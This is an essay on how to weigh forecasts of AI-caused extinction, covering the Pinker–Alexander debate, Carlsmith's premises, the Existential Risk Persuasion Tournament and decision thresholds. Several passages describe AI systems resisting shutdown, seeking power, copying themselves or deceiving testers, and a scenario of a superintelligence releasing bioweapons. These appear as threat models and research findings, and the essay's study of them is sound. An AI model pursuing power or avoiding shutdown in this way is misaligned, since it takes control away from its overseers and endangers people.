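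He also has evidence that abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found a similar pattern in rats and primates. For AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in systems' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He accepts that AI systems are still worse than people at some things, but expects even their weakest abilities to exceed the human level as the systems continue to improve.

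The common factor is strong evidence against the claim that general intelligence is a meaningless idea, but weaker evidence for a forecast of disaster. It describes how existing AI systems compare on existing tests, none of which measures the ability to take over a country. The systems' abilities may also improve together partly because companies train each new system on more of everything.

Alexander adds that Pinker has been wrong about this before. In 2022 the two took part in an argument over whether larger language models would overcome simple failures, such as being unable to add one trophy to two. Alexander expected that they would, Pinker doubted it, and GPT-4 managed easily. Alexander concludes that there is no good reason to expect progress to stop at any particular point, including just below the human level. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that progress will continue until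 systems become dangerous, and Alexander himself says that it will level off eventually.

Test scores don't address another part of Pinker's objection. He argues that knowledge of the world comes from observation and experiment, so no amount of thinking makes a system all-knowing. A brilliant chemist still has to wait to find out whether a drug poisons people after five years. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania says his article on the diminishing returns to intelligence led to a long exchange with Pinker that helped shift his own views. If extra intelligence soon stops bringing extra power, a machine could be far cleverer than any person and still fail to defeat humanity.

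The best reply is that a dangerous system wouldn't have to know everything. Alexander's argument requires a system that surpasses people, and Carlsmith's requires one that outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power. Such a system could read the results of experiments people have already done and carry out new ones. It would still need time, equipment and helpers, and people might notice what it was doing. Pinker's point is therefore a reason to doubt a sudden victory by pure thought, but a much weaker reason to doubt that machines people have put to work throughout the economy could slowly accumulate power.

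Pinker's other main objection is that stories of AI doom confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the September letter. His example is the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary machine that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips. He thinks the story also assumes, without good reason, that a machine would pursue one goal and ignore everything else. In its strongest form, the objection is that the ability to solve problems doesn't determine which problems a system will try to solve, so nobody has to build a machine that seeks power.

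Carlsmith's paper gives the standard answer, which is that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gain power as well as to avoid being switched off. For example, a system told to finish a research project will do better with more computers and money. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the radioactive waste is hard to clean up but doesn't try to prevent the cleanup.

Pinker is right that intelligence alone doesn't make a system dangerous. The system must also make long-range plans, have a goal that conflicts with what people want, and be in use before anyone corrects it. Carlsmith agrees, so he treats these as separate premises and gives them probabilities below 100%. Pinker expects careful engineering, independent oversight and human control to prevent trouble. But according to IT之家, he admits that he underestimated language models and was surprised by how recklessly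 companies released them. The second admission weakens his case, because careful engineering protects people only if companies do it.

Pinker's November article opens with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped to write, in which a superintelligence releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker sets it beside Alexander's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, which range from one in five to one in three. Doubting the story is reasonable but gives little reason to doubt the estimates, because they cover all the ways AI might kill everyone. Every added detail makes a scenario less probable, so the drones can be wildly unlikely without affecting the estimates much, and the story's vividness doesn't support the estimates either.

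Carlsmith's six premises help show how much each part of the disagreement between Pinker and Alexander affects the overall probability. A reader who gives each premise a probability of 61% gets an overall probability of about 5%. If Alexander convinces her that the first premise is certain, because machines will surely surpass people, her estimate rises only to about 8%. If Pinker convinces her that the fourth is a third as likely as she thought, because few machines will seek power, it falls to about 1.7%. Pinker and Alexander have argued at length about whether machines will become more intelligent than people, but they would probably learn more about their disagreement if each wrote down a probability for the fourth premise and named a test result that would change it.

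## Weighing forecasters by their records

Few people can judge for themselves whether capable machines will seek power, so most have to rely on someone else's opinion. An obvious way to choose whom to trust is to check who has been right before. Superforecasters have better records than AI specialists, who know more about the subject, but those records mostly cover elections, prices and wars a year or two ahead.

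*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the research, found surprisingly few studies that compare generalists like these with specialists, although many people believe the generalists have already proved better. In the best of those studies, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. The reviewers also correct a popular claim that superforecasters outperformed American intelligence analysts by 30%. The study behind it tested the best method that Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had for combining many people's forecasts, so some of the advantage may have come from the method rather than the people.

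### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute compared the two groups on catastrophes in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the 0.38%. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-range dangers in general. (A post on the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute gives the two totals the wrong way round, although its own table has 88 superforecasters answering the question about AI.)

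Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, describes its four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). People first made their forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team looked at the forecasts of other teams. At every stage people explained their forecasts. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

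The organisers counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years as a catastrophe. These were the final median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
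| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

For AI and nuclear weapons, the experts are the specialists in that danger, so only about 30 people produced the AI figures.

The last row shows that experts agreed with the superforecasters about asteroids and other natural dangers, where anyone can start from a base rate. This is one of Karger's favourite findings. He had wondered whether experts would be more alarmed about everything, perhaps because they were worse at handling small probabilities. The groups diverged where there was no base rate, and the table cannot show which of them was wrong in those cases.

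The forecasts for earlier dates show a wider disagreement about AI.

| Extinction caused by AI by | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

Spreading the 0.38% evenly, at about 0.05% per decade, puts too much of the risk in the near future, because the superforecasters gave only 0.03% to the whole period up to 2050. Moving from 0.03% to Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10% within a decade would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 370. His estimate is also well above the 1.1% given by the tournament's AI experts, and moving from their figure to his would take a ratio of about 10.

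Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has worried about AI for years, so this could have raised the experts' estimates. Karger thinks the most worried experts may have stayed away because they were busy trying to reduce the risks, which would have lowered the experts' estimates. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong. If others declined for the same reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general.

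### How little the argument changed

The tournament's organisers had reason to hope for agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for experts to contribute knowledge and superforecasters to contribute skill at prediction, with prizes to encourage honest forecasts. Someone who learns that dozens of capable people disagree with her should normally take that as evidence that she has missed something.

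In the first stage, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction by AI was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger cautioned his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, not to make much of even this change. News during those months might have reassured the experts, and people who discuss a question together don't give independent answers. In their paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views.

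Some of the debate was poor. Karger recalls an expert who relied on the estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and a superforecaster who replied that these were one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. The two made no progress. Some participants later said they were tired by the time the groups met, and that comment threads were a bad way to discuss complicated questions. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

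Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This pattern fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger is far off. Someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone in 2060 has no reason to predict anything unusual for 2024. Telling the two apart would require testing how forecasters respond to unwelcome evidence.

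### Scoring people on other people's forecasts

The organisers could pay for accuracy on questions with near deadlines. For questions about events after 2030, they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters earn points by predicting what other forecasters will say.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the basic version, in which an organiser randomly divides very accurate forecasters into separate teams and asks each team to predict the other's median answer. The teams can learn their scores within days, even if the question is about 2100.

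The scheme is supposed to reward people for finding the truth. Each team has to predict what the other team will conclude, without talking to it. If the other team is studying the question carefully and trying to get the right answer, the best way to predict its conclusion is to do the same. The designers try to rule out easier strategies, such as colluding or making a lazy guess, and they regard the scores as imperfect substitutes for scores based on real outcomes.

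Comparing forecasters with the combined forecast of their peers removes some of the luck from their scores. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance may be right to do so even if it happens, but a score based on the outcome will penalise her. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* gives this as a reason to use the peer comparison.

Scoring forecasters on how well they predict their peers' forecasts can reward a mistake that everyone shares. In 1984, a chemist would have scored very well by predicting that other chemists expected only a small loss of ozone. Antarctic measurements proved those chemists wrong a year later.

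In the tournament, each participant gave a personal forecast and predicted the experts' and superforecasters' answers. Participants who were good at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar reports the median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100.

| Group | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |

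This is weaker evidence for the lower figures than it first appears. The experts who understood other forecasters best were close to the superforecasters, but the best fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with one another, so their advantage may have come from already knowing each other's views.

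People also tend to assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was. Anyone with an unusual view who makes this mistake will get a low score, whether or not the view is correct, so a low score is only weak evidence that an unusual forecast is wrong. The scoring doesn't force people to conform, though. A forecaster who puts the risk at 20% can still score near the top if she correctly predicts medians of 3% and 0.4% for the two groups.

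### Results from the first three years

By the middle of 2025 events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute analysed them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the findings in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Neither group was clearly more accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the participants.

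The groups did differ on AI. This table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
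| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but that would be right only if the results were independent. All four probably have the same cause, which is that language models improved faster than people expected. Counting them as one surprise leaves a ratio of perhaps 3 to 1.

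On climate technology, the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and they were right about AI but wrong about hydrogen and carbon removal. Their success with AI may therefore owe something to a general habit of expecting rapid progress in their own subject, which would sometimes be right by luck.

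Two simple formulas also did well. One predicted no change, and the other predicted that the current trend would continue. The typical individual forecaster beat neither. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough for weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

The formulas' good record doesn't make them good guides to catastrophe. They did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that nothing will change gives extinction a probability of zero every year, and its record on that question would be perfect until the year extinction happened.

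The institute also divided the participants into four groups by short-range accuracy and compared their views of the risks in 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than the inaccurate ones. A reader therefore can't get a better estimate of extinction risk simply by keeping the forecasters with the best scores.

### Why short records cannot settle a rare event

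The missing correlation is less surprising given what the forecasters predicted. Before the results were in, Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried. The two groups' median short-range forecasts were very similar.

If two people give an event the same probability, the outcome cannot favour either forecaster. If their probabilities differ slightly, the outcome is only weak evidence about who forecasts better. Suppose a worried forecaster gives an event 60% and an unworried one gives it 55%. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is 1.09 in favour of the worried forecaster. If ten independent events with these same forecasts all happened, the combined ratio would still be only about 2.4 to 1.

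Rare events make scoring harder still. Imagine a machine that has the same chance of breaking down in each of 100 independent trials. One forecaster says 3% per trial and another says 0.38%. If the machine never breaks down, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower figure is

(0.9962 / 0.97)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 14

An observer who started out undecided should then be about 93% confident in the second forecaster, if those are the only two possibilities. But the AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of extinction have only one trial, which lasts until 2100. If humanity survives it, the ratio will be 0.9962 / 0.97, or about 1.03. Reaching 14 to 1 would take 100 independent centuries. Watching the present century one year at a time doesn't help, because the years are parts of the same trial.

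Some questions due in 2030 could be more informative. One is whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level general AI exists. The AI experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't. Either way, it will be direct evidence about how fast AI is improving and only indirect evidence about whether AI will kill people.

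Researchers can test how well people estimate small probabilities in general by asking about events that are rare for any one person but frequent enough across a population to count. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying by lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which was closer to the correct figure of around 1 in 50,000. In the institute's wording experiment, by contrast, nobody could tell whether the examples had improved the answers or only lowered them.

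A forecaster who did well on a hundred questions like this would have shown that she can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance. That would be a good reason to trust her forecasts about asteroids, where she can look up similar cases, but a weaker reason to trust her forecasts about AI, where nobody knows which cases are similar.

### What the two sides disagree about

If scores can't settle the matter, finding out why the two sides disagree might help. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views, including generalist forecasters and specialists. The concerned group put the risk that AI poses to humanity by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds, especially ones that events would settle by 2030.

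The institute considered four explanations for the disagreement. The two sides might not have understood each other. They might disagree about the next few years, or only about the more distant future. Or they might see the world differently in general, such as in how well they expect governments to respond to danger.

Karger thinks the evidence counts against the first two. Participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the project and largely understood the opposing arguments by the end, but they hardly changed their forecasts. Based on the participants' own expectations, the best short-range question would have closed the gap by only about one percentage point.

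One crux that did matter to both sides was whether an independent organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off without human help. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at about 1%. If it happened, they would raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1%.

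A tenfold increase is a large change of mind, so these sceptics had clearly said what would count against their view. If 2030 passes without such a finding, they should lower their estimate only from 0.1% to about 0.09%, because the present estimate has to equal the average of the possible future ones. A sceptic who gave these answers should now consider how much of the condition the attack on Hugging Face's servers has already met.

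The groups also agreed more closely on some other questions than on the headline one. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. When the institute extended the period to 1,000 years and included disasters that kill half of humanity, the concerned group's estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

The sceptics' estimate for the next 1,000 years is 30%, which is 250 times their 0.12% estimate for 2100. If the risk were the same every year, a 30% chance over 1,000 years would imply about 2.7% by 2100. Some of the difference comes from the broader definition, but the sceptics must also expect most of the danger to arrive later. People who quote only the 0.12% might miss that the sceptics think AI could eventually be disastrous.

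For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety ideas and their reactions to arguments for and against them. The experts fell roughly into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Most (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the usual name for Carlsmith's point that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek power. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas.

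Field's results are a reason to check which subjects an expert knows well. Someone can be excellent at building AI systems and have no informed view of the main argument that those systems are dangerous. The link between concern and familiarity is harder to interpret, because learning the argument may make people worried, but people who are already worried also read more about it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median risk as the other respondents, so ignorance can't explain most of the disagreement among researchers.

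The two studies also seem to conflict, since the institute's sceptics knew the argument well and still rejected it. But the studies probably describe different people. A sceptic who has never encountered the argument deserves less weight on this question than his reputation as an engineer suggests, though that doesn't apply to one who has spent 80 hours on it.

### Forecasters who grade themselves

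Outsiders can also examine how a forecaster behaves between the forecast and the deadline. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, is a good case because it published *AI 2027*, a scenario with many specific predictions for the following months.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted speed on quantitative measures, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. At that speed, developments that the scenario placed two years ahead would take about three. The scenario therefore overestimated the pace on those measures, but it was much closer than a forecast of little progress would have been. However, the AI 2027 project chose how to grade its own work, so somebody with no stake in the result should repeat the exercise.

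Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, his median for human-level general AI was 2028. By that November, he put it around 2030. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that he had moved a related forecast earlier. His median date for an *automated coder*, an AI system that can take over the programming at an AI company, had previously been late 2029.

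As with the asteroid, it is normal for a forecast to move in either direction when new evidence arrives, although newspapers tend to treat a later date as an admission of failure and an earlier one as a new alarm. Repeated changes in the same direction would be more suspicious. If a forecaster has postponed a date five times in a row, anyone can predict the sixth postponement, and the forecaster should already have allowed for it. Kokotajlo's record doesn't show this pattern, though two or three changes are too few to show much.

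This record is a reason to take his dates for AI progress more seriously than those of someone who has never made predictions that others could check. It provides much less support for his project's story about what happens afterwards. None of the predictions graded so far was about a superintelligence killing people, and a forecaster could be right about every step up to the automated coder and wrong about what such systems would do.

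### Asking AI systems

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook addresses the shortage of results by having AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI. These systems can answer thousands of questions quickly, including questions about smaller disasters that may happen soon enough for researchers to score the forecasts. Researchers could also measure how much the wording matters by asking a system the same question in percentages and in odds, without relying on a person to forget the first answer.

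The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to ask people about a similar range of harms. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public considered the death of more than a tenth of humanity, as well as a smaller harmful event caused by AI and financial losses from cybercrime. Researchers could use both projects to compare people's forecasts with those of AI systems on questions whose answers can be checked.

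It is hard to extrapolate from small disasters to large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AI killing at least 1,000 people in the next decade is 20%, and that every tenfold increase in the number of deaths makes the event one fifth as likely. The chance of at least 830 million deaths, a tenth of humanity, is then about 0.0015%. If every tenfold increase makes the event one third as likely instead, the chance is about 0.03%, twenty times higher. A few small accidents could not show which rate is correct. If a superintelligence would behave quite differently from earlier systems, neither calculation applies.

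Agreement among AI forecasters deserves less weight than agreement among separate people, even though AI forecasters have no salaries or reputations to protect. A hundred copies of one system are closer to one opinion than to a hundred. Even different systems have learnt largely from the same writing, which includes both sides' arguments and the published 0.38%. The companies that train them also have an interest in how dangerous AI appears. So far the project adds an inexpensive way to build a record that may eventually show whether AI systems forecast these smaller harms better than people do.

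### Expert or generalist

A listener who can't decide between the groups could average them. If she thinks that the AI experts and the superforecasters are equally likely to be right about extinction by 2100, her estimate is

0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 0.38% = 1.7%

If she trusts the superforecasters four times as much, the combined estimate falls to 0.9%. Long arguments about which group deserves more trust may therefore change the answer by only a factor of two. Karger resists averaging the two groups' estimates, because doing so assumes that the truth lies between them. Both estimates might be far too high, if people can't think in probabilities below 1%, or both might be too low.

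It is more useful to separate the question of when advanced AI will arrive from that of what it will do, because a listener can then trust a different group on each. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that human-level general AI had arrived by 2070 and to give the chance of human extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%. During the tournament, the median date given for advanced AI had been 2060 among the superforecasters and 2046 among the experts. Suppose, for illustration, that these dates correspond to a 55% and a 75% chance of arrival by 2070. A listener who trusts the experts on timing and the superforecasters on the effects, for example, would then combine the 75% with the 1%.

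| | Superforecasters on the danger (1%) | Experts on the danger (6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters on the date (55%) | 0.55% | 3.3% |
| Experts on the date (75%) | 0.75% | 4.5% |

The table leaves out any risk if human-level AI arrives later or not at all, which would raise every figure a little. Even so, each group's forecasts of when such AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be imply a higher risk of extinction by AI than the group gave when the institute asked for an overall figure. Among those who answered the later survey, the superforecasters' overall figure was about 0.2%, compared with 0.55% in the table, and the experts' was 2%, compared with 4.5%. The definitions differ slightly, and multiplying medians doesn't necessarily give the median overall risk, but many people in both groups seem not to have made their answers consistent. Checking an individual forecaster's answers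 for consistency takes a few minutes and doesn't require waiting until 2100.

Switching from the superforecasters' date to the experts' raises the estimate by about a third, while switching to the experts' view of the danger multiplies it by six. The experts deserve some extra trust about the date because AI's progress between 2022 and 2025 surprised them less. Neither group has a record on the danger, which depends on what goals the machines will have, how carefully companies build them and how governments react. Skill at predicting test scores is little help with any of these. Some specialists know more about the first two, and superforecasters have more practice forecasting what governments do, so it makes sense to ask each about what they know and to examine their arguments about the rest.

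## Setting the standard of evidence when the stakes are high

Someone who has examined the argument and weighed the forecasters may arrive at a rough probability of extinction by 2100, such as 1.7%, the average of the AI experts' and superforecasters' figures. She still has to decide whether that is enough. People who fear AI sometimes say that such a large danger deserves belief on weaker evidence, while critics say that such an extraordinary claim needs stronger evidence. Before choosing between them, she should ask whether the stakes affect what she ought to believe or only what she ought to do.

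### How sure is sure enough

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A factory can accept a batch of belt buckles after a fairly casual check, since at worst some buckles will break. A drug company needs much better evidence before accepting that its product doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison. Rudner concluded that accepting and rejecting hypotheses, which is part of a scientist's work, requires moral judgements.

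In *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, Henschen attributes the term *inductive risk* to the philosopher Carl Hempel. It means the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not demanded more certainty. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said in 1959 that he would have stopped if the risk had been above about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to nearly 7,000 expected deaths. Scientists can use physics to estimate the risk, but not to decide whether that many expected deaths are acceptable.

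The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research, using studies of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. A pathologist examining the livers of exposed rats will find some growths that may or may not be cancers. She risks making dioxin look too dangerous if she counts them and too safe if she doesn't. Douglas told MSUToday, Michigan State University's news site, that she kept finding scientists who justified such choices by their concern about too much or too little regulation. She thinks this can be legitimate. Researchers who test AI systems face similar choices when deciding whether an odd answer was an attempt to deceive them or a software fault.

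Elliott (2011) explains in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science* that Douglas accepts the influence of values on scientific reasoning only if their role is indirect. For example, if children will drink a chemical, a toxicologist may demand more evidence before calling it safe, but she may not treat her wish for a government ban as a reason to conclude that it is dangerous.

### Leaving the decision to others

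Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted much of Rudner's reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires judging the consequences, scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves.

His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor is deciding whether to give it to a child, and a vet is deciding whether to give it to a pet monkey. Suppose tests leave a 1 in 10,000 chance of live virus. On an invented scale, protection from polio is worth 10 points to either patient, while catching polio from the vaccine is a loss of 1,000 points for the monkey and a million for the child. The expected harm is 0.1 points for the monkey and 100 for the child, so the vet should use the vaccine and the doctor should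 not. A scientist who announced only that the vaccine was safe, or that it wasn't, would mislead one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would deny the monkey a vaccine it ought to have.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 1 in 10,000 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1 in 10,000, and so still has to make the moral judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis or any other. He admitted that his own view had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and it doesn't resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks state the laws of electricity without attaching a probability to them.

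Jeffrey's advice suits forecasts of catastrophe because people use the same forecast for very different decisions. A student choosing a career, an insurer setting a premium and a government considering a pause in AI development each have something different to lose. Jeffrey's advice doesn't remove the choices that Douglas describes, since someone still has to decide which ambiguous results to count. A forecaster can deal with that by publishing the result under each choice, as the pathologist could report one count with the doubtful growths and one without.

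Rudner and Jeffrey disagree about the scientist's job, but neither holds that a claim becomes more probable because an error would be terrible. De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2016), in *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal*, argue that even the argument from inductive risk assumes that moral and social values never determine what the evidence is. The stakes can change how probable a claim must be before a person should act on it, but they don't change the likelihood ratio. For example, a smoke alarm is no more likely to be right because children are asleep upstairs, but there is more reason to respond to it.

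### Raising a credence in order to be safe

Rounding a frightening probability upwards can direct money to the wrong programme. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 3% chance of an equally deadly pandemic. She has money for one programme, and either would halve the danger it addresses. If she treats the AI risk as 10% to be on the safe side, the AI programme will look like the better choice, although the pandemic programme would prevent three times as many expected deaths.

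| Programme | Honest estimate of the risk | Risk it removes | Estimate she uses | Risk she thinks it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1% | 0.5 points | 10% | 5 points |
| Pandemic | 3% | 1.5 points | 3% | 1.5 points |

The official chooses the AI programme and leaves people exposed to a percentage point of risk that she could have removed. Raising both estimates tenfold would rank the programmes correctly again, but it would make both look ten times more valuable than they are compared with hospitals or schools. Raising a probability is cautious for some decisions and reckless for others, so no single adjustment is safe for all of them. The official can be cautious openly by giving more weight to deaths or acting at a lower probability. The opposite mistake is to call a risk negligible because reducing it would be expensive.

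A more extreme form of caution ignores probabilities. For cases in which nobody can justify a probability for each hypothesis, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the *minimax* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. Jeffrey objected that this treats nature as an intelligent opponent who wants to hurt us. Two people who fear different things would each have to assume that the world was arranged to frustrate them in particular. He conceded that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but said we lack an account of when it is. The same gap weakens the argument that extinction is so bad that people should assume the worst about AI. Someone could also assume the worst about stopping AI, for example that it would prevent the discovery of a cure for the next plague.

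### The action threshold

A person who keeps her honest credence can still act on a small probability. If *p* is the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss it would cause and *C* the cost of preventing it, then prevention is worth its cost when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

With a cost of 1 and a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%. Jeffrey uses nearly the same numbers in a playful example from Plato, in which Socrates admits he may be wrong to think that inquiry leads to knowledge but insists on inquiring anyway. Jeffrey calculates that if knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort, inquiry makes sense even if its chance of success is one in a thousand.

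The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both above the 0.1% threshold, so the two groups can agree to pay for the precaution even though they disagree about the probability of extinction. Their disagreement would matter if the precaution cost enough to put the threshold between their estimates.

| Cost of prevention (loss = 1,000) | Threshold | At 0.38% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | Act | Act |
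| 10 | 1% | Don't act | Act |
| 50 | 5% | Don't act | Don't act |

This also shows when better evidence is worth getting. Suppose a listener thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right, and prevention costs 10. Her average estimate is 1.69%, so she should act, with an expected gain of 16.9 − 10 = 6.9. If she could first find out which figure was right, she would act only if it was 3%. She would then have an equal chance of gaining 20 or nothing, for an average of 10. Finding out is therefore worth 10 − 6.9 = 3.1, almost a third of the cost of prevention. If prevention cost 1 or 50, finding out would be worth nothing, because neither answer would change her decision. This calculation assumes that the danger doesn't grow while she waits.

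The formula also assumes that prevention removes all of the risk. If a measure removes only a fraction *e* of it, the threshold becomes C / (e × L). A precaution that costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk has a threshold of 1%, so the two groups disagree again. Estimates of *e* for AI policies are at least as uncertain as estimates of *p*, yet they get far less attention. *L* here covers only people alive now. If it included every person who might ever live, the threshold would fall almost to zero, which raises the problem of fanaticism.

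### Thorstad's demand for an argument

Any positive threshold is useless if people can pick whatever probability they need to exceed it, as David Thorstad (2025) complains in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He says that several claims behind the concern with existential risk are implausible to begin with, and that their supporters have not offered enough evidence to overcome this. Some supporters don't dispute either point, but reply that the claims deserve at least a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, and that 1% is enough when the stakes are so high. Thorstad objects that they have not given any reason for the 1%.

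One hypothesis Thorstad challenges is the *time of perils*, the claim that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be very safe afterwards. The hypothesis matters because if the risk instead stayed at 20% per century, humanity would last only about five more centuries on average, and surviving this one would gain little time. The versions that imply an enormous future require the risk to be high now, to fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and to stay low for perhaps a million years. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to assign this combination a probability of 1%, or even one in 100,000.

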